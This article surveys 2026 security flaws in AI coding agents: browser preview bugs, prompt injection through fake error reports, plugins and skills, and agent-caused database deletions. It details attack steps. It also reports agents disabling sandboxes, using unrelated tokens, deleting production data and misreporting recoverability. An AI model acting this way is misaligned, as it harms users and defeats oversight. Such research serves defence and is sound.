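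A built-in browser usually uses an existing engine to display pages and run their scripts, but the coding tool's developers build the rest. They create the address bar, choose which files a page may open, and can add direct connections between a page and the agent. All five vendors had relaxed the usual restrictions to let the agent look at open tabs or show a preview of a project on the user's disk. Forever checked whether the three rules still held after these changes and found that one of them failed in each product.

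### Local pages that could read the whole disk

Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop broke the rule about files. A local page is an HTML file that the browser opens from the user's disk rather than from a website. Ordinary browsers restrict such pages heavily because anyone can send a person an HTML file as an attachment or put one in a downloaded folder.

Developers often find the restriction annoying. For example, a report page that loads its figures from a second file in the same folder may stay blank until the developer starts a small web server to deliver both files. Makers of coding tools with one-click previews therefore have a good reason to relax the restriction.

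VS Code and Claude Desktop partly relaxed the restriction on local pages reading files, letting a page read only those inside the project folder. But they applied this limit only to the page itself, not to web workers, which are scripts a page can run in the background. A worker could therefore read files anywhere on the disk. Codex had no folder limit, so a local page could read those files directly.

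In Forever's demonstration, the attacker's project looks like a dull financial report. The developer downloads it and asks the assistant to set it up according to its README, the file of instructions that comes with most projects. The assistant replies with a link to one of the project's HTML files. When the developer opens it, the page looks normal, but its script reads the developer's files and sends them to the attacker.

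The script still has to find the files worth stealing. Forever's version mapped the disk one folder at a time, using the hidden index files that macOS writes into every folder a user has opened in Finder. On Forever's own test machine, it collected SSH keys, which log a developer in to servers, along with .env files, private documents and npm access tokens. This mapping method works only on a Mac, but many tools keep their keys in standard places, so an attacker targeting another system could often guess where to look.

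According to Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026), a real attacker could also steal cloud credentials and the session databases of the browsers installed on the computer. This weakens one of the main arguments for a separate built-in browser. Its profile may contain none of the user's logins, but a page open in it could reach the files where the everyday browser stores them.

The model contributes very little to this attack. It offers a link to a file in the project, which is a normal way to finish a setup, and its context doesn't have to contain any instruction to steal anything. The page's own script reads and sends the data. As a result, most safeguards against prompt injection have nothing to detect or block. A filter for suspicious text would have only an ordinary README to scan, and no tool call follows the click, so no permission prompt would appear.

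VS Code's sandbox doesn't clearly help with pages in the built-in browser either. Microsoft's release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026), describe it as limiting what terminal commands can access.

The developer has to click a link once, but the link comes from their own assistant at the end of a job they asked for. Cornelißen argues that people extend their trust in the agent to the link. Someone who would never open an HTML attachment from a stranger might well click it. Cornelißen advises developers to look through a stranger's project before letting an agent set it up, and not to open its local pages in the built-in browsers of Codex or VS Code until the vendors have fixed those browsers. A regular browser restricts the same file much more tightly.

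### A page that could write in the agent's task box

Cursor's built-in browser broke the rule about commands by giving web pages an interface that could push content into Composer, the box where the user writes tasks for the agent. Such an interface could help a developer who wants to point at a faulty button on a page and have the agent repair it, but Cursor's was open to every site.

An attacker who can put text in the task box is in a better position than one who relies on ordinary prompt injection. Vendors train their models to give a web page's text less weight than the user's words, but text in the task box appears where the user's words usually do.

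On Forever's page, the developer saw only a button labeled "Start setup". Hidden instructions on the page led the agent to propose a command that would install an npm package and to ask the developer to approve it. If the task box was otherwise empty, pressing Enter approved the command. An npm package can run its own script during installation, and this one opened the Calculator app, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker could have started any program with the developer's full privileges.

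Cursor's sandbox blocked the installation at first. The agent then switched the sandbox off and ran the command again, although nothing on the page had told it to. In PromptArmor's test of Antigravity, the model similarly used the terminal to print a file that Antigravity wouldn't let it open. In both cases the agent went around a restriction to finish its task. A sandbox gives little protection if a misled agent can turn it off.

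The attack didn't work every time, and the researchers say the result depends on the model. The flaw in Cursor's interface let a stranger's text into the task box, but the model still had to act on that text, and a more cautious model might not have.

### A page that could show a false address

In the browser preview of GitHub's Copilot app, a web page could set the text shown in the address bar. The app checked only that the text looked like a web address, not that it matched the page's actual address. An attacker's page could therefore display "github.com/login" above a fake login form.

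Phishers have long tried to forge the address bar. Browser makers have spent years preventing this because the address bar is the one part of the window that a page shouldn't be able to fake. People learn to check it before they type a password, but in Copilot's preview, checking it would have given them false reassurance.

The app passed the same false address to the agent, so even if the agent was careful about where it entered passwords, neither it nor the user could have corrected the other. Cornelißen recommends signing in to sites in a regular browser and not relying on a built-in browser's address bar.

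### Which flaws the vendors have fixed

| Product | What a page could do | Reported by Forever | Vendor's response | Fix status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read files anywhere on the disk | July 27, 2026 | No reply to Forever; OpenAI told The Register it was working on a solution | No fix listed in version 0.166.0 (October 29) |
| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the disk, through a web worker | September 10, 2026 | Declined, citing Workspace Trust | No fix listed in version 1.145 (November 4) |
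| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the disk, through a web worker | July 23, 2026 | Declined, then accepted another company's report of the same problem | Unclear; no fix announced by October 30 |
| Cursor | Put content into the agent's task box | September 10, 2026 | No reply to Forever | Fixed October 1, without a security notice |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | Fixed before Forever reported it | GitHub fixed it independently | Fixed in version 1.1.29 (October 13) |

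Forever had confirmed the Copilot flaw on September 26, in version 1.1.27, but GitHub released its fix before the researchers had sent a report.

Release notes that don't mention a fix are weak evidence that a flaw remains. Cursor fixed its browser without a notice or a version number, and Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same. Claude Desktop's status is the hardest to judge. Anthropic declined Forever's July 23 report but accepted one that Noma Security, another security company, filed a day later. Neither Anthropic nor the researchers have said whether a fix followed, and Anthropic didn't answer The Register's questions. A cautious user would assume that all three file-reading flaws remain unfixed.

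Microsoft and Anthropic rejected Forever's reports because of Workspace Trust, a prompt where developers choose whether to trust a project folder when they open it. This reasoning has some merit, because a developer who trusts a hostile project and has an agent set it up may well run the project's code anyway, and that code could steal the same files without using the browser.

However, both tools had a check that was supposed to keep local pages inside the project folder, even in a project the user trusted, so trusting a folder evidently wasn't meant to give access to the rest of the disk. Running a project's code also normally requires a command, which a permission prompt or a sandbox might stop, whereas exploiting the browser flaw takes only a click on what looks like a report. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever, told Zorz that an AI coding tool is unusable in a project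 the user hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

The November release of VS Code that lists no fix for the flaw also adds a preview feature to the built-in browser. When an agent works on a remote machine, the feature lets the browser load pages through that machine, so that the developer can see an application running there. Users have to turn the feature on, and it has no known connection to the file flaw. But it changes which computers a page in that browser can contact, so somebody has to check the browser's rules again whenever a feature like this is added.

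### Browser extensions and messages from the "user"

An extension that connects an agent to the user's own Chrome has a different weak point, which is how it determines whose messages to act on. Chrome itself still enforces the ordinary rules for web pages.

In March 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw called ShadowPrompt in Anthropic's Chrome extension. The extension trusted messages from Anthropic's subdomains, which are addresses under a company's main one, as mail.example.com is under example.com. This let any website send the extension a prompt as though the user had typed it.

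Large companies run many subdomains, often with other firms' software on some of them, so an extension that trusts them all is about as safe as the least secure one. As with the Cursor flaw, a stranger's text could take the place of the user's request. But the Claude extension works inside the signed-in browser, so the request could have involved the user's email or bank account as easily as a project.

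Attackers can also get in through a malicious extension. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described research in which a single extension hijacked the AI features of five products, including Claude, that are built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. Some of the demonstrated attacks gained access to files, sensors and browser data.

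An extension normally works within the permissions the user gave it at installation, which can be broad enough to do damage without any AI. An agent increases the risk when it can do more than the extension can. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* gives an example involving Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work to Claude Desktop from a phone or a browser. Anybody logged in to claude.ai could reach Dispatch from an ordinary session, so an extension with permission to control that one website could send instructions to an agent that runs commands on the computer.

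Forever's extension submitted four prewritten prompts and automatically clicked the "Allow" buttons on the web page. Claude didn't install the unfamiliar package at first, but it did after a follow-up message written as if the user were reassuring it, and the package opened Calculator. Approval buttons are supposed to show that a person has agreed, but the extension could click them itself.

The browser and the desktop app didn't have to be on the same machine, because Dispatch connected all the devices on one Claude account. In the case Weizman thinks should worry companies most, an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, and a malicious extension on the employee's home computer then runs code on the laptop, which holds the company's source code and cloud keys. Even if the company controls every extension on the laptop, it doesn't control the one on the home computer.

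The attack requires a malicious extension with control over claude.ai, which is already a serious compromise. Forever reported the problem on May 14, 2026. Anthropic acknowledged it as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October.

### A hostile connection that takes over the browser

In EMBRACE, a page inside the browser attacks the tool around it. In November 2025, the security company Knostic showed the reverse by using a rogue MCP server to take over Cursor's built-in browser.

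An MCP server that runs on the developer's computer is an ordinary program and can change files there. When Cursor registered Knostic's server and requested its list of tools, a script altered some of Cursor's internal code. Cursor didn't verify that code, and the altered version let Knostic put its own code into Cursor's built-in browser.

Anyone who controls the browser's code can change what any page shows and read what the user types into it, without having to trick the model or the user with a clever page. The address bar can display the correct address the whole time, so checking it doesn't protect the user, and neither does visiting only trustworthy sites.

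This attack is harder to start than one that needs only a visit to a web page, because the developer has to connect the hostile server first. Knostic, which sells a product that protects coding agents from such attacks, told Cursor about the problem before publishing it. Knostic says the underlying issues are not new and credits earlier researchers such as Rehberger.

### Ordinary bugs or a result of the design?

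One test of whether a flaw is an ordinary bug is whether the vendor could fix it without changing the feature. By that test, most of the flaws in EMBRACE are ordinary bugs. Copilot could display the page's real address without making its preview less useful. VS Code and Claude Desktop could extend their existing folder limit to web workers, and Codex could add such a limit and still show previews. Cursor fixed its flaw in three weeks.

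However, the five products each broke one of the same three rules, probably because each vendor took a component that is safe only when isolated and connected it to files, a terminal or an agent. Every new connection needs its own check, and missing a single case, such as the web worker, can defeat the other checks.

In January 2026, months before EMBRACE, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* had reached a similar conclusion about browsers with AI agents in general, identifying inadequate isolation as the root cause of their vulnerabilities. The security company analyzed the browsers in terms of trust zones, parts of a system that deserve different amounts of trust and so need barriers between them. It exploited missing barriers in several products, with results ranging from false information shown to the user to private data leaking from one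 site to another.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two well-known web flaws. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run inside another website, where it can access the visitor's data on that site. In cross-site request forgery, one site makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and the second site treats the request as the visitor's own. An agent that reads text on one site and then acts on another can produce much the same effects without an injected script. Web developers did eventually build defenses that worked against the original flaws, but it took years, and Trail of Bits writes that with agents "we're essentially starting the security journey over again".

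The best evidence for a deeper conflict comes from a University of Washington test of seven AI browsers, presented on April 26, 2026, at a workshop on AI agents. The same-origin policy prevents a web page from reading a different site embedded in it. Four of the seven browsers met the conditions for an attack in which the agent reads the embedded site anyway, and the researchers completed that attack against Atlas.

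Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, counts all four as vulnerable. That is reasonable as a warning, but it goes a little beyond the evidence, which is a completed attack on one product. The seven were AI browsers for the general public, and OpenAI has since retired Atlas, so the counts don't apply directly to the browsers in coding tools. The mechanism could still apply, because coding agents also check their work by looking at screenshots, which include whatever the page has embedded.

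A vendor can't fix this as cleanly as the problem with Copilot's address bar, because seeing the page the way a person does makes the agent both useful and vulnerable. Firefox's restricted view of the page and Google's limits on which sites an agent may use for each task both restore a barrier, but they also reduce what the agent can do. One of the Washington researchers said that these systems may become trustworthy in time but are "not there yet".

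Remote control of desktop agents also creates a security risk. Anthropic retired Dispatch, but Weizman says that two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, permit the same attack because they are designed to let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. Weizman argues that being logged in to a website doesn't prove that the user authorized a command on their machine. Forever had not yet published the details when Weizman made the claim about these features on November 4. Anthropic could require confirmation on the computer itself, where no browser extension could reach it, but people use these features when they are away from that computer and couldn't confirm.

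## Risks from connected services, plugins and repositories

A coding agent can receive text or code from outsiders even with its browser turned off. Developers connect agents to outside services, install add-ons that give them new abilities, and ask them to set up code that other people wrote. In 2026, security researchers demonstrated an attack through each of these routes.

### A fake error report

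When a website breaks in a customer's browser, it can automatically report the error to its developers. Many companies collect these reports with Sentry, an error-tracking service. The reports come from customers' browsers, so the key for sending them has to be in the website's public code, where anybody can copy it. The key only allows sending reports, and Sentry tells its customers that the key is safe to publish.

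That was reasonable while only people read the reports. But Sentry also has an MCP server, which lets a coding agent fetch them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack called agentjacking that takes advantage of this:

1. The attacker copies the public key from the target's website and uses it to send Sentry an invented error.
2. The text of the report includes a "Resolution" containing a command. Its formatting makes it look just like Sentry's own advice when the MCP server passes it on.
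3. Some time later, a developer asks the agent to fix the unresolved errors.
4. The agent fetches the report and runs the command, which installs the attacker's npm package with the developer's full rights.

The package can then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. In this attack, a connection that could only read an error log let strangers send text to an agent that could already run commands, even though such a connection looks like one of the safest to add.

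Muncaster (2026) reports in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the agentjacking attack worked 85% of the time against popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack. Ordinary security software had little to detect, because the developer's own agent was running a normal installation command.

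Tenet also found 2,388 organizations whose public keys could be used to submit a fake report. That is only the first step of the attack, and an organization is at risk only if somebody there has also connected an agent to Sentry and lets it run commands. Tenet can't tell from the keys how many organizations meet those conditions. It sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from reporting a large number.

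Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific string. Sentry has a point, because an error report has to include whatever text the broken program produced, and an attacker can keep rewording a command. The same weakness affects any service that passes on text from the public, such as a support ticket system.

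Two more attacks of this kind followed in August. Coker's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) describes a second Tenet technique that uses fake reports. Tenet says half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to it. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) describes how one malicious GitHub issue, a post that anyone can usually make on a public project, could attack automated workflows that use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attack could steal credentials and run the attacker's code inside the workflow. All three companies released mitigations, but organizations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

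### A plugin that differs from the reviewed version

A plugin is an add-on that gives a coding agent new abilities. It may connect the agent to MCP servers or add skills, which are files of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of job. Plugins run with the agent's permissions, so a malicious one can read the developer's files without bypassing any security controls.

Marketplaces try to protect users by reviewing a plugin's code and then pinning the plugin to the version they reviewed. Git identifies each saved version by a commit hash, a 40-character string. If the agent always installs the version with the reviewed hash, the plugin's owner can't substitute different code after the review.

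In September 2026, the security company AIR showed in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents requested a plugin's pinned version but never checked which version they received. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent.

Constantin (2026), in an article also called *Plugin4Shell*, describes how an attacker could use this. Git lets people give a branch (a separate line of a project's development) almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash, the identifier of a saved version. If a branch's name matches a saved version's hash, Git picks the branch. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could put malicious code in a branch named after the approved hash. The agent would install that code and report it as the approved version. Gemini CLI had a different naming problem with the same result. The fix is one line of code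 that compares the installed version with the approved one and stops if they differ.

According to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so malicious code could replace a harmless, long-installed plugin without any action from the user.

AIR reported the flaw in June. By September 21, according to Constantin, Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, starting with Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A marketplace could partly make up for unpatched agents by accepting plugins only from hosts that forbid branch names resembling hashes, which in practice means GitHub, but that wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

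The attacker needs control of a repository behind a plugin that people already use. This is difficult to get, but AIR's earlier research suggests that attackers can do it. In one experiment, AIR reports that taking over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use affected 134,000 agents. In another, it published a malicious skill, which spread until AIR could control more than 26,000 agents. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter. Its claim that "millions of agents" were affected refers to agents with the flaw, not agents that anyone attacked.

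### What skill marketplaces contain

Studies differ widely on how dangerous public skill marketplaces are. Trent cites one by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical problem in 13.4% of the skills examined. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed only 157 as malicious, or about one in 600.

Snyk's critical problems include passwords that authors carelessly left in files, which can hurt users, while the 157 are only the skills that researchers confirmed as malicious and exclude any that escaped detection. Most users are therefore more likely to install a badly made skill than a hostile one. But a single attacker was behind more than half of the confirmed cases and imitated well-known brands, so a user searching for a familiar name could be in more danger than the average user. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, attackers placed many malicious skills on one marketplace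 that directed agents to download a program that stole browser passwords, server keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Once a hostile skill is installed, the agent will probably follow it. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports on an August 2026 study in which Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 harmful skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded 95.5% to 96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% of the time on Qwen Code, a similar tool built around the Qwen models. This large gap could come from the models as much as from the tools around them.

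These rates are far higher than those in Anthropic's own prompt injection test. One likely reason is that a skill is supposed to contain instructions. Vendors can train a model to distrust commands in a web page, but an agent that distrusted the commands in its skills couldn't use those skills.

The day after Yang and colleagues submitted their study, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and MCP settings. A shared format saves both developers and attackers from rewriting a plugin for each tool.

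### A repository with no malicious code in it

Developers often download and run other people's projects, and a coding agent can take over the tedious work of installing what a project needs and fixing whatever goes wrong. In June 2026, 0DIN, an AI security team at Mozilla, showed that letting an agent do this can be dangerous even if the project contains no malicious code.

In 0DIN's demonstration, the developer asks Claude Code to set up a project. The setup produces a believable error, and the agent tries to fix it with what looks like an ordinary installation command. The command causes the computer to fetch text from a DNS record and run it. DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and its records can also hold short texts written by a domain's owner. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, explains that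 the entire attack was in this record. Running the text opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine.

Ferreira (2026), in *AI coding agents can be tricked into installing malware*, counts three levels of indirection, each of which seems harmless. Neither a scan of the repository nor a careful person reading every file would find malware. The agent doesn't see the harmful command before it runs, so training the model to refuse such commands doesn't help. The domain's owner can also change the record at any time, so a project that passes a real test one day could be used in an attack the next.

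A person setting up the project by hand might well have made the same mistake, but an agent can go from the error to the fix in seconds, possibly while the developer is doing something else. A sandbox without network access would help more than a warning, because the attack depends on contacting an outside machine.

Some attacks use the repository's settings instead. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let a repository run commands through seven coding agents, four of which had no patch at publication. Git keeps each project's settings in a hidden folder called .git, and some of these settings name programs for Git to run. An agent that uses Git to check what has changed can start such a program as a side effect. Copying a project with Git normally leaves these settings behind, so the risk comes mainly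 from projects that arrive another way, such as in a ZIP file.

### Safe tools that are dangerous together

Tools that look harmless individually can together meet Willison's condition for data theft. If an agent can read a customer database, fetch web pages and send chat messages, a hostile page could contain instructions to look up customers and send their details to the attacker. Reviewing each tool separately would miss this danger, because it depends on what else is connected, and the model decides the order of tool calls only while it is working.

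*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find such combinations. It covers 10,121 MCP servers, offering 90,200 tools, collected from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025. Its program, SCAN-MCP, first finds the code behind each tool. A language model then proposes ways an attacker could misuse one tool, or pass something from one tool to another until it does harm. Fixed rules discard proposals that don't fit together, such as a chain that starts with something no outsider can influence.

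SCAN-MCP reported 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) required more than one tool. These reports are unconfirmed and don't measure how common real flaws are. The researchers picked 100 servers at random, in proportion to the marketplaces and programming languages in the collection, and tested every report on those servers in an isolated machine. They confirmed 124 of 150 reports, including 19 of the 20 that involved several tools. In those 19 cases, the harm didn't occur when they used only the last tool in the chain.

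In one confirmed attack chain, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as those that delete files, and another that writes files. An attacker who can influence the agent gets it to write a blocked command into a file and then run the file. The command tool allows this because it checks only the text of the request, not the contents of the file. In PromptArmor's test, Antigravity's agent got around its file restriction in a similar way.

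In another confirmed chain, the agent opens the attacker's website in a browser, clicks the file-selection button, and uploads a private file from the developer's computer. Zha and colleagues reported this to the maker of a widely used browser-control server. The maker first replied that the problem was outside the project's security scope, then patched the server's upload handling about two weeks later.

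The 19 confirmed chains were on nine of the 100 servers. That is the best available figure for how common dangerous combinations are, but the sample is small, so the true share of servers could plausibly be from about 5% to 16%. Nine is also probably an undercount for this sample, because the fixed rules discard some real problems. When the researchers turned off several of the filters, they confirmed eight more chains but also got a great many false alarms.

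For users, the share could be lower, because many of the 10,121 servers may have few users and the oldest data is from early in MCP's history, so some of the flaws may be gone. It could also be higher, because the study only looked for chains within a single server. A developer who connects several servers also gets all the combinations between them, which reviewing the servers one at a time won't reveal.

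### The Cline release and other real victims

Researchers carried out most of the attacks above on machines they controlled, but in February 2026 an unauthorized release of Cline, an open-source coding agent, reached real users. The attack began with another AI agent, which the project used to sort issues posted on its GitHub page.

Cline used an agent that read issues, which anyone could post, and could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in an issue's title could make the agent run an outsider's code. That code had no direct access to the keys Cline used to publish new versions, but it could tamper with stored files that were later reused by the publishing process, which did have the keys. Khan reported the problem on January 1 and published it on February 9, after which Cline quickly removed the agent. Cline also tried to replace the exposed keys but left one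 working.

On February 17, someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. According to Cline's security advisory, the attacker had added an instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that can be given broad control of a computer. The release was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. Fewer people were probably affected, since automated systems also download packages. Cline published a clean version, revoked the key and stopped using long-lived keys to publish on npm. The attacker could have installed any other program, including malware, in the same way.

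Trent describes a more damaging case from September 2026, reported by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. An attacker took over an active session of an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious package. An employee had less reason to doubt a recommendation from the company's own assistant than one from a stranger. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories and got into a package the company published.

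### Why one approval isn't enough

A developer who connects a tool usually approves it once, based on its description and perhaps its code. Both can change afterward. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with an MCP server that first offered a harmless tool. After the user approved it, the server changed the tool's description to include hidden instructions for the agent. These made the agent send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker through a second, trustworthy server, so the malicious server didn't need its own access to WhatsApp.

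The coding tool can detect this kind of change by saving the description and the code's hash when the user approves them, and asking for approval again if either changes. Plugin4Shell was serious because the agents appeared to have this protection when they didn't. Trent recommends turning off automatic plugin updates wherever a tool doesn't verify what it installs, though this can also delay security fixes. Automatic updates should stay on for the coding agent itself, because users of Claude Code and Codex needed a newer version of the agent to get rid of Plugin4Shell.

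An approved source can become dangerous without changing if a stranger takes control of something it refers to. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which tells AI agents where to find documentation. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers found such files on major companies' sites mentioning software packages whose names nobody had registered. The researchers registered one, and in less than an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server.

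A saved copy can't help with the data a service returns. An error tracker is useful only because its contents keep changing, so the developer can't approve next week's reports in advance. But the developer can limit what the agent can do after reading them. An agent that summarizes error reports in a session with no terminal and no access to keys may still be misled by a fake report, but it can't install anything or leak the company's passwords.

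## Harm the agent causes without an attacker

A coding agent can also delete a database or expose a key while trying to finish an ordinary task from the user, even when no attacker has planted anything for it to read.

### Overstepping and honest mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two ways an agent can cause harm without an attacker. In overstepping, which Anthropic calls "overeager behavior", the agent understands the user's goal but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved, such as using a password it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it may delete a database that other people depend on, thinking it is a test copy.

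Suppose an agent is repairing a company's login page and the staging site rejects its access key. If the agent searches the developer's home folder, finds an administrator's key and uses it, it has overstepped, even if the repair works. Now suppose the developer asks the agent to empty the test database, but a settings file wrongly connects the staging site to the live database. The agent follows the instruction and erases real customers' records.

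A rule such as "ask before deleting anything important" can prevent overstepping if the agent follows it. It does little against mistakes in which the agent fails to identify data as important. Credentials that can't access the live database protect against both, and a delay before deletions become permanent makes either kind of error easier to repair.

### Cases from Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior and has published a few cases from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote Git branches, which are on the server that the whole team uses, selected some by a pattern in their names, and deleted them. It had inferred that the request covered the team's branches, although the user may have meant only the local ones on their own computer. The agent could delete the remote branches because it had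 access to a Git login with permission to change the shared repository.

Anthropic briefly describes two other cases without saying what the engineers had asked for. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal compute cluster, a group of machines that employees share. Perhaps a job there needed code from GitHub, and the agent inferred that it should supply the token to get the job running. The agent could upload the token because it was able to read it and copy data to the cluster. Anyone who could read the uploaded copy could then have used GitHub as that engineer.

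In the other, an agent attempted migrations on a live production database. A migration changes a database's structure, for example by removing a column. Developers routinely write migrations and try them on a test copy first, so the agent may have treated applying them to the live database as the natural next step. It could try only because it had a connection to that database. Anthropic doesn't report any damage.

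Anthropic attributes all three cases to overstepping, but it also says the branch deletion came from a misinterpreted instruction, so the two categories aren't clearly separate. Another example from the log is even harder to classify. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a cluster, chose the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. The job could have been a colleague's. The agent may have made an honest mistake about who owned the job, but it also acted on a guess when it could have asked.

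Several of Anthropic's cases began when something blocked the agent's first attempt. After a login error, one agent searched configuration files for other keys. Another reran a failed deployment with the safety check turned off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Automatic approval blocked that attempt. Antigravity's agent similarly printed a restricted file through the terminal.

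Developers want some of this persistence, because an agent that gave up at the first error message would be of little use. Most errors in programming are faults to work around, but an error from a deliberate restriction can look much like any other.

### The PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane says that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that it had a routine task in the staging environment.

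The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send Railway the delete command. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Crane could see.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete databases. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but he concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but its API, which other programs use to send it commands, deleted volumes at once.

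The agent also had written rules against this. Cursor's standing instructions told it not to run destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. But these rules were only text in the agent's context, and Railway's API would accept the command even if the agent broke them. Crane doesn't say which of Cursor's approval settings was on.

Afterward, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked first. If that's accurate, the agent overstepped by using a token meant for another purpose, and it also made an honest mistake about what the command would destroy. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible account from the conversation so far, and that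 account may not match what produced the action.

More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database in full, according to Abdelwahab.

Other customers couldn't have counted on the same result. In the Railway support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a user who had lost a volume on April 13 asked for help, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that users can now undo API deletions for 48 hours too, and said it made the change after the agent deleted a production database.

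### A course platform and a code freeze

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses for data engineers. This was closer to an honest mistake, because the user had asked the agent to delete something. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without the file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

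Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then wrote that it would use Terraform's "destroy" command because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. That seemed sensible to Grigorev, but the command deletes whatever the state file lists, and the old file listed the entire course platform.

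The agent had permission to run Terraform on the live systems, and the command skipped Terraform's confirmation prompt. The platform lost all its automatic snapshots and its database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

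Grigorev accepts the blame. Claude had recommended keeping the two projects separate, and Grigorev had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan by hand, and agents no longer run the commands. The new backups are independent of Terraform, and a nightly test checks that they work.

The best-known case from 2025 involved Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications for its users. In July, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr. Leo's Lightbulbs reports the loss of records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The Stack reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, but the freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's access to the database.

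Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this "should never be possible". Replit began separating the development and production databases automatically. With that separation, an agent that ignores a freeze can still damage the development copy but should not be able to reach the live data.

The agent reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, according to the posts that LatestLY reproduces. He later told Fortune (2025) that the lesson was to challenge such statements. After an agent wrongly deletes data, its report on what can be recovered may be as unreliable as the judgment that led to the deletion.

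### Deleted files

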